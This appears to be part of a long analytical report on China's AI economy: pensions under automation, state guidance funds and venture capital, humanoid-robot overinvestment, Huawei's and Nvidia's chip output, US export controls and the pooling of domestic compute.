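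Automation also makes pensions harder to fund, because they rely on contributions from wages. Chinese employers generally pay 16% of an employee's wages into the basic pension system, and employees pay another 8%. The system therefore receives 24,000 yuan a year for a worker earning 100,000 yuan, but nothing for a robot doing the same job. China now has about four people of working age for each person over 65, and The Star reports a projection that this ratio will halve within two decades.

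Suppose everyone of working age has a job and the average pension is 40% of the average wage. With four workers for each pensioner, contributions of 10% of wages would cover the cost (40% ÷ 4), but with two workers the rate would have to be 20%. Higher productivity does not lower the required rate if pensions rise as fast as wages. It helps only if pensions rise more slowly, so that retired people fall further behind workers, or if the government raises money from sources other than wages.

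The government could do that by taxing the profits of companies that automate, or by using dividends from state-owned firms. Either would move some of the income from automation to people who will spend it. China's large state sector might make this easier than in the United States. But the government would have to choose to make such transfers, since new technology doesn't produce them automatically. Weak household spending suggests that the government has not yet done so on a large scale.

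### Factory, office and care work

AI will likely replace people much faster in some kinds of work than in others, and the fastest changes won't necessarily come where workers are scarce.

Factory work suits automation best because the tasks often repeat and the machines already exist. Guojun He, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, told McCarthy that sustained gains from robots and AI could keep industrial output steady or rising with fewer workers, though they would not fully offset the effect of a shrinking workforce. Small workshops that make many products in short runs will find it harder to automate than carmakers will, because someone has to set up the robot again for each new product.

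Language models are improving fastest at office work, where China has unemployed graduates rather than a shortage of workers. Qian and Liu cite industry estimates suggesting that generative AI could improve efficiency by 30% to 45% in customer service and 20% to 45% in software engineering, but only 3% to 5% in sales. These gains would raise national output wherever they occurred, as long as the people who lost their jobs found other useful work. The mismatch between workers and vacancies makes that harder.

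An ageing population needs more care, which is the work machines do worst. A care worker may help someone wash, notice that they have stopped eating and calm them down, all within half an hour in a cramped flat. Few robots do any of this. Almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold worldwide in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), but the largest group, 117,000, moved goods.

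As factories need fewer people, a growing share of China's workers will probably work in jobs like care, where output per person rises slowly. A lifting machine may let one carer move a patient who used to need two, but helping that patient eat lunch still takes as long as before. Slow growth in these jobs could hold back productivity across the economy even if factories become extremely efficient.

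## Does Chinese state money reach the right AI projects?

Judging by their policy documents, Chinese governments do more for the companies that make AI than for the care homes and small workshops that could use it. Public money does the most good when a project is worth more than it costs and no one else would have funded it. If private investors would have funded a robot maker anyway, the state gains little beyond a share of the profits. Economists have fairly good evidence on this for facial recognition and state venture capital, but much less for chips and robots.

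### From a city budget to a start-up

Much of the money moves through government guidance funds, which officials set up with public money to draw other capital into favoured industries. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia) dates them to 2005. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links their later growth to a 2014 change in the budget law, which tightened control over local borrowing. An order in December 2014 also stopped cities from setting their own subsidy rates. City leaders still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they began buying shares in companies instead of giving them grants. By the early 2020s, government funds were making about 40% of China's venture investments.

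Suppose a city puts 1 yuan of tax revenue into its guidance fund, and a state-owned company adds 0.5 yuan. The fund could buy shares in a start-up directly, but *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that 73% of government venture money went through another fund. In this example, the guidance fund puts its 1.5 yuan into a smaller AI fund, whose professional managers raise another 3.5 yuan from insurers, companies and other cities. At a common fee of 2% a year, the managers take 0.5 yuan over five years. A robotics start-up gets the remaining 4.5 yuan in exchange for shares.

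If the AI fund later sells those shares for 9 yuan, its managers typically keep a fifth of the 4 yuan profit. The investors share the remaining 8.2 yuan. The city supplied a fifth of the money, so it gets 1.64 yuan back. If the start-up fails, the city loses the 1 yuan it put in. Many funds also have to invest locally, so a city can gain jobs and tax revenue even from a poor investment.

The city can report that 1 yuan from its budget "mobilised" 5 yuan. Adding up the sizes of the two funds gives 6.5 yuan, although only 4.5 yuan reached the start-up. The outside money may be largely public too. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* said that state-backed investors' share of the money in yuan funds rose from 20% in 2014 to 41% in 2023.

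The state also helps companies without becoming a shareholder. Approved high-tech companies pay 15% tax on profits instead of the usual 25%, and companies can generally deduct their research spending twice. For a high-tech company, 100 yuan of research therefore cuts the tax bill by 30 yuan instead of 15. A lab without profits has no tax to save yet, so these tax breaks help Alibaba more than a start-up.

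State-owned banks lend to industries the government favours. Cities also give start-ups vouchers for part of the cost of renting computing time, and Shanghai promised 600 million yuan of these in 2025. Public bodies buy AI products worth about $5.6 billion a year, according to Beraja and colleagues.

### Announced money and spent money

| Source of money | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
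| Guidance funds, all industries (2023) | $1.52 trillion | What the funds hoped to raise |
| Government venture funds, all industries (mid-2023) | $912 billion | The funds' capital |
| The same funds, AI companies only (2000–2023) | $184 billion | Money invested |
| National chip fund (rounds in 2014, 2019 and 2024) | 687 billion yuan ($103 billion) | Registered capital, some of it still to come |
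| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | Registered capital |
| Extra chip subsidies | Up to 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) | A reported plan |
| Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms (end of 2025) | 3.63 trillion yuan ($543 billion) | Debt that borrowers must repay |

Cheng and colleagues cite the $1.52 trillion as a target, and the loan figure comes from Paul Triolo in the DigiChina forum. Arcesati attributes the chip subsidy plan to Bloomberg. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion both as money invested and as the funds' total capital. It is probably total capital, because they also say that the $184 billion for AI companies was 23% of all the money invested, which implies that the funds invested about $800 billion.

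Even the $184 billion overstates investment in AI as most people understand it. The researchers counted any company whose registered business mentioned AI or a related term such as big data, robotics or automation, which gave them 1.4 million "AI firms".

Registered capital can take years to arrive. Six state-owned banks promised 114 billion yuan to the third chip fund and have ten years to pay it. That fund was also a founding partner of the national AI fund, so adding the two funds' capital together counts some money twice.

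The four largest American hyperscalers invested more in the third quarter of 2026 than Chinese government funds had put into AI companies in 23 years, but this comparison is of little use. The Chinese figure excludes tax relief, cheap loans, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's spending on their own data centres, while the American one includes Amazon's warehouses. A fund that buys shares may get its money back, whereas a company that buys a server has to earn the money back by using it. Wages and construction also cost less in China, so the same sum buys more there, except when a lab is buying Nvidia's chips.

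Loans are even harder to compare. If state banks charged technology firms one percentage point less than the market rate on all 3.63 trillion yuan in loans, the subsidy would be about 36 billion yuan a year.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

A government can also help an AI company by giving it data. When a Chinese police force hires a company to analyse its surveillance video, the company can train its software on far more faces than it could easily collect itself. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

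Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this helped companies develop products for other customers. They matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one contract. They then compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per resident to firms whose first came from an area with few. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have been misleading, because police forces may choose companies that are already better or have better connections.

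Companies in areas with more cameras released about two more commercial products over three years, such as software that tracks shoppers around a store, than companies in areas with fewer cameras. They also made more software for the government, so police work did not replace commercial work. Before the contracts, the two groups had released software at similar rates, which makes it more likely that the extra data caused the difference.

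This is strong evidence that public purchasing can help an AI industry grow. But it is based on a count of products, which is a poor measure of quality or profit, and the program that sorted the software by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time. The result may not apply to language models, because labs train them mostly on text and code and would have little use for police video. Hospital records or recordings of factory work could be more valuable to makers of medical AI and robots. The gains in facial recognition also came from watching people in the street, and a count of products does not include that harm.

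### The companies that state funds choose

State venture funds seem to choose weaker AI companies than private funds do, but the companies they choose then grow quickly. Beraja and colleagues found that, by the time they received investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much software as state-backed ones. By the end of 2023, state-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, a larger increase than that of privately backed companies.

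Part of this difference comes from starting small. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 has grown by 500%. One that goes from 6 to 24 has grown by only 300% but has added more products (18 versus 10). Similarly, privately backed companies still produced more software in total.

There is better evidence that state funds reach places private investors neglect. Private funds cluster in rich coastal regions, and some poorer provinces have almost none, while government funds are spread more evenly. Local knowledge also seems to help. Companies backed by a fund from their own region later produced more software than companies with outside backers, although their earlier records were similar.

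Private investors often follow the state. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both state and private money, about 71% received state money first. DeepSeek was an exception, since most of its state money came after it had succeeded. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly. They may take the state's choice as a sign of quality, or they may expect officials to treat the company well. If they mainly want official favour, their investment is weak evidence of the quality of the company's technology.

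Cheng and colleagues studied all industries, using the 2014 law to separate cause from effect, since cities that had relied most on subsidies had to change the most. Their estimates imply that a city that had given out twice the subsidies of another, relative to the size of its economy, later had about 30% more government venture investments (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30) and 27% more private ones. It had about 5% fewer new companies, but those companies started with more capital. Its patents also attracted more citations. It was granted more patents too, but that increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for different trends in each province.

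These results suggest that buying shares works better than giving grants. But the number of new companies may have fallen only because fewer people start a business when the grants stop. Government funds also preferred older and larger companies, which probably need help least. This doesn't contradict their choice of companies with weak software records, since an established manufacturer may have produced little AI.

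### The cost to the whole economy

In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated that government support for favoured industries, through cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, costs about 4% of national output a year. They used listed companies' accounts and the land registry. On 2025 figures, that would be around 5.6 trillion yuan, though AI receives only part of it.

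Subsidies can also draw workers and machines away from companies that would use them more productively. If a subsidised factory uses them to make goods worth 80 yuan when another company could have made goods worth 100, the country loses 20 yuan of output. The economists estimated that industrial policy lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2% in this way. That is roughly how much a shrinking workforce reduces growth over three years, at 0.4 percentage points a year.

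The estimate relies on a model and on data from listed companies, so it leaves out DeepSeek and most robot start-ups. It also gives little weight to learning that may help companies later, or to the security of making chips at home. It is a good reason to doubt that the support generally pays for itself, but it cannot show whether a particular chip plant was a mistake.

Shipbuilding offers a more detailed guide to which kinds of support work. *China's Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, used data on shipyards around the world and found that government support greatly increased China's market share but left the industry fragmented, with idle yards. Subsidies for production and investment made some sense if the goal was market share, but paying new companies to enter was wasteful. The government could have avoided much of the damage by favouring more productive yards. A city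 that pays for its own robot maker because it does not have one yet is repeating the entry subsidies, the least successful part of that policy.

### Why cities copy one another

Local officials have good reasons to support the same industries. Beijing publishes its priorities, and a mayor can point to a new factory as an achievement when reporting to superiors. The NewsDay column *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, by the IMF economists, lists this duplication among the system's costs.

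Suppose China needs ten robot factories, and each costs a city 100 million yuan and brings it 400 million yuan in jobs and taxes if it survives. If 30 cities each build one, each factory has a one-in-three chance of surviving. The expected benefit is about 133 million yuan, which exceeds the cost, so building makes sense for each city. But together the cities spend 3 billion yuan to get ten factories that should have cost 1 billion.

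Because of the competition, no one has to wait for Beijing to choose a site, and the ten factories that survive may be better than ten that planners would have picked. But the same process produced China's rush to build data centres, some of which now stand idle. Rules that make funds invest locally add to the waste, because they stop a city from backing a better company elsewhere.

### The crowd of humanoid robot makers

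On 27 November 2025, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao warned that more than 150 companies were making very similar humanoid robots, which could flood the market and squeeze out real research. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) described the warning as a rare official expression of concern about the technology. But the government also promised to support core technologies and testing sites, and the five-year plan the following March named humanoids as a strategic industry.

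Investors gave more weight to the encouragement. Humanoid makers raised 81.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, and makers of parts such as robotic hands raised another 14.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026). The figures come from GGII, a Chinese market research firm, and do not separate state from private money. GGII expected Chinese sales of only about 10 billion yuan for the whole year, roughly an eighth of what the humanoid makers had raised.

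GGII expected Chinese companies to ship just over 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, compared with forecasts of more than 60,000 at the start of the year. Investment cooled in the fourth quarter, and a price war is likely to continue. GGII expects the average price of a large humanoid to fall from 268,000 yuan to 234,000 yuan in 2027.

Factories can now make humanoid robots in large numbers, but Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that manufacturers still have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production at that scale. Executives interviewed for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) said the machines struggle with tasks that need intuition or depart from a programmed routine. Building more factories will not solve that problem, though robots at work can supply useful training data.

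Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) counted at least 29 robotics companies, including makers of other kinds of robot, that had closed or gone bankrupt since the start of 2025. Infore Robotics reached a valuation of $500 million ten months after its founding, with money from investors linked to ByteDance and Meituan, but it could not sell enough industrial robots and entered liquidation in July 2026.

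Private investors therefore made some of the same mistakes as local governments, perhaps partly because official enthusiasm encouraged them. The coming shake-out may also be mild. GGII expects more than 15% of humanoid companies to close or be bought within three years. If the share were 15% to 20%, at least 120 of the 150 companies in the NDRC's warning would remain.

### Lessons from electric cars and solar panels

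Defenders of this system see the waste as an unavoidable part of learning. Supporters of company-led development make the same argument for funding many attempts, but taxpayers bear more of the losses in China when most of those attempts fail.

Failed companies can leave useful suppliers behind. People's Daily's *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes makers of heated towel rails, small motors and smartphone parts that now also supply the robot industry. Robots often account for less than 1% of their sales, so most could survive the collapse of several robot companies they supply. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and has an interest in presenting this favourably, but such suppliers make it cheaper for the next company to build a robot.

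Electric cars are the most encouraging precedent. China subsidised purchases for more than a decade before ending the national subsidies in 2022. Many start-ups failed, but in 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla. Much of the money went to companies only when someone bought their cars, which gave them a reason to make cars people wanted. A city that pays for a robot factory before the factory has customers doesn't create that incentive.

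Solar power shows both the benefits and the costs. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the DigiChina forum that Chinese manufacturers can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. That is more than three times the 315 gigawatts China installed in 2025. The excess capacity has made panels very cheap worldwide but has cost manufacturers heavily.

Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made doubled. If large humanoids followed the same pattern, cutting their price from 268,000 yuan to 100,000 would take about 4.4 doublings, or a total of 21 times as many robots as companies have made so far. Subsidised production could reach that total sooner, but doing so would be worth much less if the robots still could not do the work.

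A second solar panel produces as much electricity as the first, but a second language model that does the same things as the first adds little, because anyone can copy the first almost for free. Models also go out of date within months. Publishing them reduces the waste, since other labs can learn from the results. Private investors paid for most of China's leading models, so the case for public money is weaker for models than for chips.

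Chipmaking has more in common with solar manufacturing, because factories improve with practice. If a plant raises the share of its chips that work from 40% to 80%, each usable chip costs half as much. But a chip plant can cost tens of billions of yuan and needs scarce engineers and equipment, so spreading the money across many cities can slow everyone down. Local officials in Wuhan backed HSMC, a chipmaker that planned to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed in 2020 without producing a commercial chip.

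The national chip fund can concentrate its money on fewer, stronger companies, but that gives a small group of officials great power over who receives it. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had run the fund or managed its investments.

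## Can state coordination make up for a shortage of advanced chips?

The national chip fund will take years to yield chips as good as Nvidia's, if it ever does. Until then, Chinese planners hope to get more work out of the chips the country already has. They are moving data centres west, connecting them and renting out their spare capacity. These measures can help a hospital or a small factory use AI, but they do much less for a lab training a frontier model.

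### Why a count of chips can mislead

A lab needs the same chips to train its next model and to serve its current users. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and is now a common unit of compute, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in training it might reach only 40% of that. A lab with 30,000 H100s could finish the run in about six days, but if users' requests kept 20,000 of them busy, it would need 17 days. The lab also needs compute for the many experiments that come before a final run.

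Chips also differ in how fast they read their memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses, which here means up to 100 gigabytes at one byte each. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second. It could produce about 16 tokens a second for a single user (1,600 ÷ 100), although its processors could do the arithmetic for thousands a second. Nvidia's B300 reads five times as fast. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. The fastest memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked memory chips, and China makes little of it.

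In training, thousands of chips work on parts of the same problem and sit idle while waiting for one another's results. Within Nvidia's rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. A system it introduced in 2025 links 384 chips, and one due at the end of 2026 links up to 8,192. Distant chips in the larger system share connections, so the system works well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

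Software is also one of Nvidia's biggest advantages, and Huawei's is years behind. Epoch AI notes that the program used to run a model can change a chip's real performance more than tenfold. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### Each country's share

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, going by where the chips have ended up.

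| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute that has reached each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Share of AI compute that companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

The figures in the top row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes Chinese-made chips. For ownership, Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including their data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the Chinese share, excluding smuggled chips. That share has fallen over time.

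Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The one-third share is based on the middle estimate of 660,000 and implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s.

The industry ministry's figure is similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. If the ministry used the same measure for its August 2026 figure of 2,185 exaflops, that would equal about 2.2 million H100s. The dates differ, though, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because little information about the country's computing is public.

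These totals also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. As Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling, American rules generally allowed such rentals, so Chinese labs have had more compute than the chips inside China provide.

Total compute matters even if the best Chinese and American models are equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's larger stock of chips would help it transform its economy and keep its technological lead even after China caught up on benchmarks. With more chips, a country can run more agents for more businesses and try more ideas for the next model.

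### Huawei's output and the memory bottleneck

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4% as much compute.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the Ascend 950 and B300, in thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |

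Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output of compute is only 6% of Nvidia's. The estimate understates China's total output because it leaves out other chip designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. But these companies compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory.

Memory is the main limit for now. About 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use slower memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The other 510,000, about a third of the total, depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the American export controls of December 2024 or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

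Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026, Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times the total computing power that Huawei could achieve with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

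China's chips are hard to improve because export controls keep out the best chipmaking machines. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will fit into the same area in Nvidia's newest chips. Under very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be a huge increase, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

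Chinese labs can train on domestic chips if they accept higher costs. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tests that claim against public evidence. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that, for at least the next few years, developers will still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

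### American controls, from shipping to renting

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| November 2023 | Licences also required for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce |
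| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote use |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 rule on subsidiaries still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

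The January 2026 rule relaxed the controls on the H200, which is newer than the H100 but well behind Nvidia's best chips. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that sellers must now certify that American buyers have enough chips and send the chips they want to export to an independent American laboratory for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips entering the United States for those tests would presumably face a 25% tariff first.

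The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar scale. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that could not import an advanced chip could usually rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

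Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips can run a model for many businesses, but are far too few to train a leading one. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Those already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

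BIS also extended its chip-export licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted American companies operating there. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

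Export controls still do not fully cut China off from advanced chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Beijing's own limits, and Moonshot's schedule

Part of China's shortage of advanced chips results from Beijing's own decisions. In September 2025, the internet regulator reportedly told companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips. In November, Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. In January 2026, as Washington was making Nvidia's H200 easier to buy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the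 chip into the country.

Beijing has not completely banned foreign chips. Arcesati describes a mixed approach in which companies may use some of them for more advanced tasks while Huawei and other domestic suppliers gradually improve and win customers. This gives Chinese chipmakers revenue and experience, but labs have less compute in the meantime.

Some Chinese labs seem unwilling to wait for domestic chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that American officials allege Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. If they are right, Kimi K3, China's best-known open model of 2026, relied on hardware that both the American and Chinese governments were trying to keep out of China.

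Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That is a worst case, and a company may exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes. But the forecast suggests Moonshot does not expect China's own data centres to replace the foreign ones soon.

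### How the state tries to stretch its chips

The government's oldest remedy is "East Data, West Compute", a programme launched in 2022 to move computing from the crowded eastern cities to inland regions with more land and cheaper electricity. By 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The study's publisher, the Estonian research centre ICDS (2025), says in a summary that the programme has made progress but has had logistical problems.

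One of the western sites is Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre there cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is enough for serious training work, but only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The 15th Five-Year Plan adds a National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool capacity across the country. A company in Shanghai would submit a job, and the scheduling system would look for a data centre with suitable idle chips, perhaps in Gansu. The company would send its data there, pay for the hours it used and get the results back. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that the plan also supports compute leasing and government purchases of computing services. Small firms could rent chips by the hour instead of buying them.

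Planners also want organisations to move from their own computers to public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Kendra Schaefer argues in the same forum that large cloud companies allocate chips more efficiently than thousands of small sites can. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which is now an engineering problem, but it can directly improve how existing hardware is used.

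China has spare computing capacity. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres in the west of the country were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

Schaefer's figures for "cloud utilisation", about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, are weaker evidence of idle chips. They come from CAICT, a state-backed think tank. They probably show how far organisations have moved to the cloud, not that 72% of China's chips are idle.

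### Distance, mixed chips and large training runs

Distance matters little for a chatbot. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds, a delay few users would notice. But a factory robot that has to stop before it hits someone needs a computer nearby.

Training one model across distant sites is much harder because the sites have to exchange so much data. Suppose two data centres train a model with 100 billion parameters and share their adjustments after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend more than 60% of their time waiting (16 ÷ 26).

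Engineers can reduce the wait by using faster lines or by letting each site do more work before comparing results. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. But Google owned the sites, used its own chips and controlled the network between them, whereas China's local data centres have different owners and equipment.

Pooling different kinds of chips can waste much of the added computing power. If 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 chips half as fast receive equal shares of each training step, the fast ones finish early and wait. The 2,000 chips together then train a model no faster than the 1,000 fast ones would alone. Giving the slow chips smaller shares helps, but engineers also have to make the same program run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's software, which differ.

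China has built an experimental network to deal with some of these problems. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, repeats a claim that this network links computing in 40 cities at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The figure means little unless we know what kind of work the network was doing. A scheduler can send out thousands of unrelated jobs with almost no loss of efficiency, but chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly.

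Even running a very large model requires closely linked chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take at least 22 of Huawei's 950PR chips, which have 128 gigabytes each. Smaller models for factories and clinics are much easier to distribute, so pooling suits AI Plus better than frontier research.

### What better use could add

Suppose China has the equivalent of two million H100s. Half are in large, well-run clusters that are busy 80% of the time, and the other half are in local data centres that are busy 25% of the time. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the share of time they are working:

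(1 million × 0.80) + (1 million × 0.25) = 1.05 million

| How busy the local data centres are | Effective compute, in fully busy H100s | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.05 million | – |
| 50% | 1.30 million | 24% |
| 80% | 1.60 million | 52% |

The 24% gain is based on an assumed even split, and it would be smaller if fewer of the chips were in badly run centres. A gain of that size would still be valuable to a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. The labs could also benefit indirectly by moving some user requests to local data centres and keeping their best clusters for training.

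But the gain happens only once. When every data centre is busy 80% of the time, the remaining 20% is needed for repairs and sudden peaks in demand. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. At that pace, a 24% gain equals about three months of growth, and a 52% gain about five and a half. To get the 52% gain by buying chips instead, China would need nearly 700,000 more H100s, each busy 80% of the time. Nvidia is producing that much computing power about every 11 days.

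Better software can achieve more than better scheduling. Jin and colleagues cite vLLM, an open-source program that lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests at similar speed. They found that Chinese researchers emphasized such methods more after the 2022 controls. These gains come mostly from companies and researchers rather than planners, and American labs can use many of the same methods.

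### How American companies get their compute

In the United States, the large cloud companies buy chips years ahead and rent capacity to whoever will pay, and no government agency assigns computing jobs to data centres. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A lab that runs short can pay more, as Anthropic did when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter.

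American compute is fragmented too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the capacity goes to users other than frontier labs. Google's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, which would make a national pool awkward in the United States as well. But this hardly matters to Google, because it has enough of its own chips. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in one recent quarter, more than half the number of chips Huawei may produce in all of 2026.

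An American company can also put enormous numbers of chips in one data centre. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the Tennessee site has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, more than half of the roughly two million that China had at the end of 2025.

When companies choose sites, they look for land, fast network connections, tax breaks and local officials who will approve construction quickly. They often build in several states at once, so a refusal in one place does not stop them. For the largest projects, the hardest thing to find is now often enough electricity.

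## Does China's electricity buildout give it an advantage in AI?

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). OpenAI warns that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI, but it also wants faster permits for power plants, which gives it a reason to make the gap sound alarming. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because of its lower energy costs, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Trivium China (2025) says China has plenty of power but lacks advanced chips, while the United States has the opposite problem. China's advantage therefore depends on how far its electricity can make up for its lack of advanced chips.

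### What a data centre needs from the grid

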